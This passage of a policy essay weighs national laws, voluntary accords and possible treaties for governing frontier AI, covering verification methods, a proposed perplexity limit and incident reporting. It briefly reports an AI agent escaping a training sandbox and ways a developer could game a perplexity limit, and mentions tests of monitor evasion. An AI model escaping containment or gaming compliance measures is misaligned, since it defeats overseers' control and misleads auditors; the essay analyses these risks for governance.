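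These duties under the Act began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models a year later, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies can show that they meet their binding duties under the EU AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The code's safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, and it treats risk assessment as continuing throughout a model's life. This overlaps heavily with what companies promised in Seoul. However, the Act did not grow out of those promises, since EU governments gave it final approval on the day the companies announced them.

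Europe's rules are still subject to pressure. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI by 16 months, according to Tanner and colleagues. But it had to amend the law publicly to do so, whereas a company can revise its own policy whenever it likes. European governments have accepted detailed binding law for companies while exempting AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

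### American policy

The United States has no comparable federal law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licences or advance approval. Its figure is more exact than the Bletchley statement's, but 30 days is only a maximum. Tanner and colleagues also note that the scheme does not explain what the government should evaluate during that time.

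That autumn, Donald Trump accepted some limits on AI but resisted rules. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reports in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two remarks don't strictly contradict each other, because a guardrail could be a voluntary test. His condition about China concerns competition, so a rule that bound both countries would in principle meet it.

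The United States has endorsed some international texts on AI. In June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement favouring growth and the adoption of AI. It had earlier endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which sets out nothing for frontier developers to do. It refused to sign the Paris statement and opposed the UN panel, though neither would have bound it either. In both cases it objected to global governance of AI, even in an advisory form.

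### China's position

China supports a larger role for international institutions but has said much less about limits on frontier models. It endorsed the declarations in Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, China's delegate urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. This position requires nothing of Chinese developers and appeals to many poorer countries.

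China is also building an institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it during a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation. States normally set up international organisations by treaty, so China seems willing to accept binding agreements on cooperation. But it has not yet proposed a treaty that would bar its own developers from building certain models.

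## How far the weapons record applies to frontier AI

The history of arms control gives some idea of the chances of a treaty in which China or the United States proposed to stop its own companies from building certain models. The pledges that became law mostly restricted weapons of little military value and had a major power's support. Frontier AI is far too valuable to fit that pattern well, but some other conditions for an agreement are more favorable than they are for autonomous weapons. For example, fewer countries are involved.

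### What states would give up

None of the eight arms-control pledges restricted anything as widely useful as frontier AI. Governments that renounced blinding lasers, for example, gave up a weapon their armed forces could do without. A government that capped its best AI models would lose income, scientific results and military advantage. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, write in *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

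States would give up much less by accepting narrower limits. No government wants a model that escapes its developer's control or helps a terrorist make a pathogen. A promise to prevent either would resemble the understanding between the United States and China on nuclear launch decisions, in which each side agreed to avoid something it already feared. Limits on hacking ability would be harder to agree on, because armies and intelligence agencies want models that can break into computers.

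### Companies and the governments that would bind them

A weapons treaty mainly regulates a state's own armed forces, but a treaty on frontier AI would oblige each state to control private companies. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between two governments could cover most of the frontier, whereas dozens of countries have armed drones. Three governments negotiated the 1963 test ban, which suggests that agreement is easier with few parties. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so the number of developers a treaty would need to cover will probably grow.

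Neither major power is leading efforts toward a treaty, though some American companies have asked for common rules. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. These companies were asking for limits that their government was reluctant to impose, whereas in 1995 the Pentagon made the US Army give up a laser it was still buying.

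Washington's main response so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, and its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The White House was also considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding accord would give the United States a domestic rule to offer other governments, as it had with blinding lasers, but Donald Trump's opposition to "robust regulation" in November makes one unlikely soon.

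National law can also create support for a treaty, because companies under a strict law want their foreign competitors to face the same one. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. American exporters complained that their rivals could still pay bribes, and the US government pressed other governments until they agreed to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997. The EU's AI Act may produce less pressure of this kind, since it already applies to foreign developers that sell in Europe. This route can also be slow, as the bribery convention came twenty years after the US law.

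### What inspectors could see

Companies train frontier models in data centres that hold many thousands of chips and can use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. In this respect data centres resemble the battleships of the 1920s, which rivals could count without inspections. Autonomy in a drone is harder to detect because it may be only a software setting. However, satellite images cannot show whether a data centre's chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

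Researchers have proposed three main ways to learn more.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and inspection of computing clusters | Large undeclared sites, missing chips | What the chips compute, more efficient training methods, work spread over small sites |
| Checks on the chips | Large undeclared training runs, training beyond an agreed limit | Chips without the equipment, dangers in a permitted model |
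| Shared model evaluations | Dangerous abilities in the models tested | Models hidden from the testers, abilities the tests fail to bring out |

Under the first method, states would declare every cluster above a certain size. Other states would compare the declarations with satellite images, electricity use and chip sales, and inspectors would count the chips. These checks could probably expose a large secret site, which may be enough to deter a patient government.

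Counting chips reveals much less about the models trained on them. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, far below outside estimates. Some of those models advanced the frontier. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it may not cover many of these Claude models. A treaty with a fixed computing threshold would have the same problem and would be harder to amend than a state law.

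Chip-based checks would examine the computations that chips run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. In one design, a device would record a hash of the model at intervals during training, much as Altmann's scheme would for drone attacks. Inspectors could later repeat a short stretch of the training on a secure computer and check whether the result matched. This would let them confirm what a cluster had been doing without taking the model away. But much of this equipment does not exist yet, and nobody has tested it against a state determined to defeat it. The many chips already in use would also need new devices.

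Shared evaluations are further along. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. For this inspection, Anthropic gave the evaluators a high level of access and let them publish their main conclusions about risk, but it redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because that evidence could have helped other developers.

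Coe and Vaynman described the same problem in military inspections. Here the company had invited an independent organisation to inspect it. A Chinese inspector at an American laboratory, or an American one in China, would presumably see much less. Other governments might accept conclusions from an evaluator they trusted without seeing the evidence, but METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

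In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic commits to going further by embedding evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure, so the evaluators would need to keep renewing their tests.

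### OpenAI's proposed limit and Anthropic's reply

An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows how hard it is to make a pledge on frontier AI precise. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should agree on common limits and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a basis for comparing developers. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November and called for evolving limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

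The measure comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a value that developers agreed not to go below.

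An auditor can calculate perplexity, but nobody can calculate whether human judgement is "appropriate". However, Constantin notes that OpenAI's Altman and Brockman, who proposed the measure, did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since companies can hardly agree on a limit before agreeing on what to measure.

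Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the loss curve for Anthropic's models and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems or writing good code. The figures Faisal gives for four OpenAI models show how much this matters. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

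| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

The measure is also easy to game. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's point that a developer could, with little effort, make a model's loss look worse without weakening it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a model that gave a probability of one in a million to a symbol that makes up one token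 in a thousand. That would raise the loss by up to 0.014.

Auditors could read the training code and data, or briefly retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. But Larsen and colleagues point out that even changes made without intent to deceive, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, can make the measurement less clear.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

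These objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki, however, wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements and had acknowledged that perplexity leaves out later training. Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, combines a capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Embedded auditors would check the results. This approach covers far more of the danger but would be harder to write into law, because governments would have to agree on tests that keep changing.

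The weapons pledges that became binding did not need a proxy for danger. The ban on lasers designed to blind people, for example, applies to the harmful weapon itself. A limit on perplexity would apply to a proxy, which can fail to match the actual danger. A pledge on AI could avoid this problem by specifying an action, such as telling other governments about an accident.

### How a pledge to report incidents could become law

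Governments could promise to tell each other promptly when a frontier model developed on their territory causes serious harm abroad, or nearly does. This would demand much less than a limit on capability, because it would not stop anyone from building a model. Nuclear safety offers a precedent. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents that could affect other countries. After Chernobyl in April 1986, governments drew on them to write the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which they adopted that September.

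Governments would first have to define a serious incident. In September 2026 an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment that OpenAI used for training. Companies would probably resist a definition that covered such escapes when no outsider was harmed, because reports could reveal their methods and damage their reputations. Intelligence agencies would want their own use of AI exempted.

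Next, national laws would require companies to report safety incidents. The EU's AI Act already requires this for the most capable models, and the California law gave frontier developers 15 days to report a critical one. Officials in Washington who see any new duty as a step towards heavier regulation would resist such a law. Large companies might object less, since one federal rule would be simpler than a different rule in every state.

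Governments would then have to share the reports with each other. The planned channel between the United States and China for AI incidents could be a start. Security services on both sides would resist sharing details, because a report on how a model failed may also show how to attack it. A short notice that an incident had happened, without the technical explanation, would be easier to accept but less useful.

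A treaty would add a deadline and specify who receives the notices. The current American administration would probably object, as it did even to an advisory UN panel. Russia might too, since it rejects having states report to each other on cyber norms. The United States and China would have reason to limit who is notified, while countries without frontier developers would want to hear about any model their citizens use. Armed forces would ask for an exemption, and the 1986 convention would be a precedent, since it leaves notice of accidents with nuclear weapons optional.

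Checking compliance would be the hardest step. Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow announced the accident. Similarly, if a model broke into a foreign company's computers, the victim might expose it, but a near miss inside a laboratory leaves nothing for outsiders to detect. Embedded evaluators could report it, though companies would resist letting them tell foreign governments, and their own governments would probably resist even more. A first treaty would therefore be more likely to cover incidents with victims abroad than near misses. It might also take a disaster to bring one about, since governments had voluntary guidelines in 1985 but did not make them binding until after Chernobyl.

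### Binding rules now, later or not at all

The best evidence for binding rules now comes from the companies. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after the September escape, "at a real competitive cost", and argues that cautious developers need shared rules so they do not fall behind. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone in February, though Faisal reports that it delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in November. These pauses show that companies will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage without a law requiring it, but also that each company decides for itself when to stop and restart.

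The pace of AI development is another reason to act now. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge leap to GPT-6.2. A treaty would be slow to respond to such changes, as the talks in Geneva suggest. The urgency is therefore a better argument for national laws, which a few governments could pass quickly, than for waiting for a treaty.

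People who prefer to start with voluntary rules can point to the same exchange over perplexity. Within two weeks, two competitors published data that developers rarely share, and critics found serious problems with the proposed limit. If governments had already put the limit in a treaty, they would have had to renegotiate the treaty. Larsen and colleagues still want companies to adopt the limit under a reasonable third party, because they expect companies to improve it as people find ways around it.

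But publishing a curve does not restrain anyone. Mowshowitz records that Altman connected the proposal to the White House accord, in which companies agreed to develop standards. The voluntary route would look much more credible if the signatories set a first limit, named an outside auditor and accepted a compliance deadline. If they are still comparing measures in a year or two, the effort to govern frontier AI will start to resemble the autonomous weapons talks.

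The case against any treaty rests partly on what might happen when a limit ends. Companies under a cap could keep discovering better training methods that they were not allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues warn that this unused progress could leak or be stolen, and that a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. A state that cheated or withdrew first might gain a large lead over one that complied. The Biological Weapons Convention gives some support to this fear, since the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme after the United States gave up its own. Checks built into chips carry a different risk, because whoever controlled them would have considerable power over everyone else's computing.

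Larsen and colleagues reply that stored progress makes a limit harmful only if the later surge outweighs the time gained. They would also restrict research on better training methods, but small experiments are much easier to hide than a data centre, so that part of an agreement would be hard to verify. These objections are serious for a cap on capability but hardly apply to a duty to report incidents, because breaking that duty would give a government some secrecy, not a better model.
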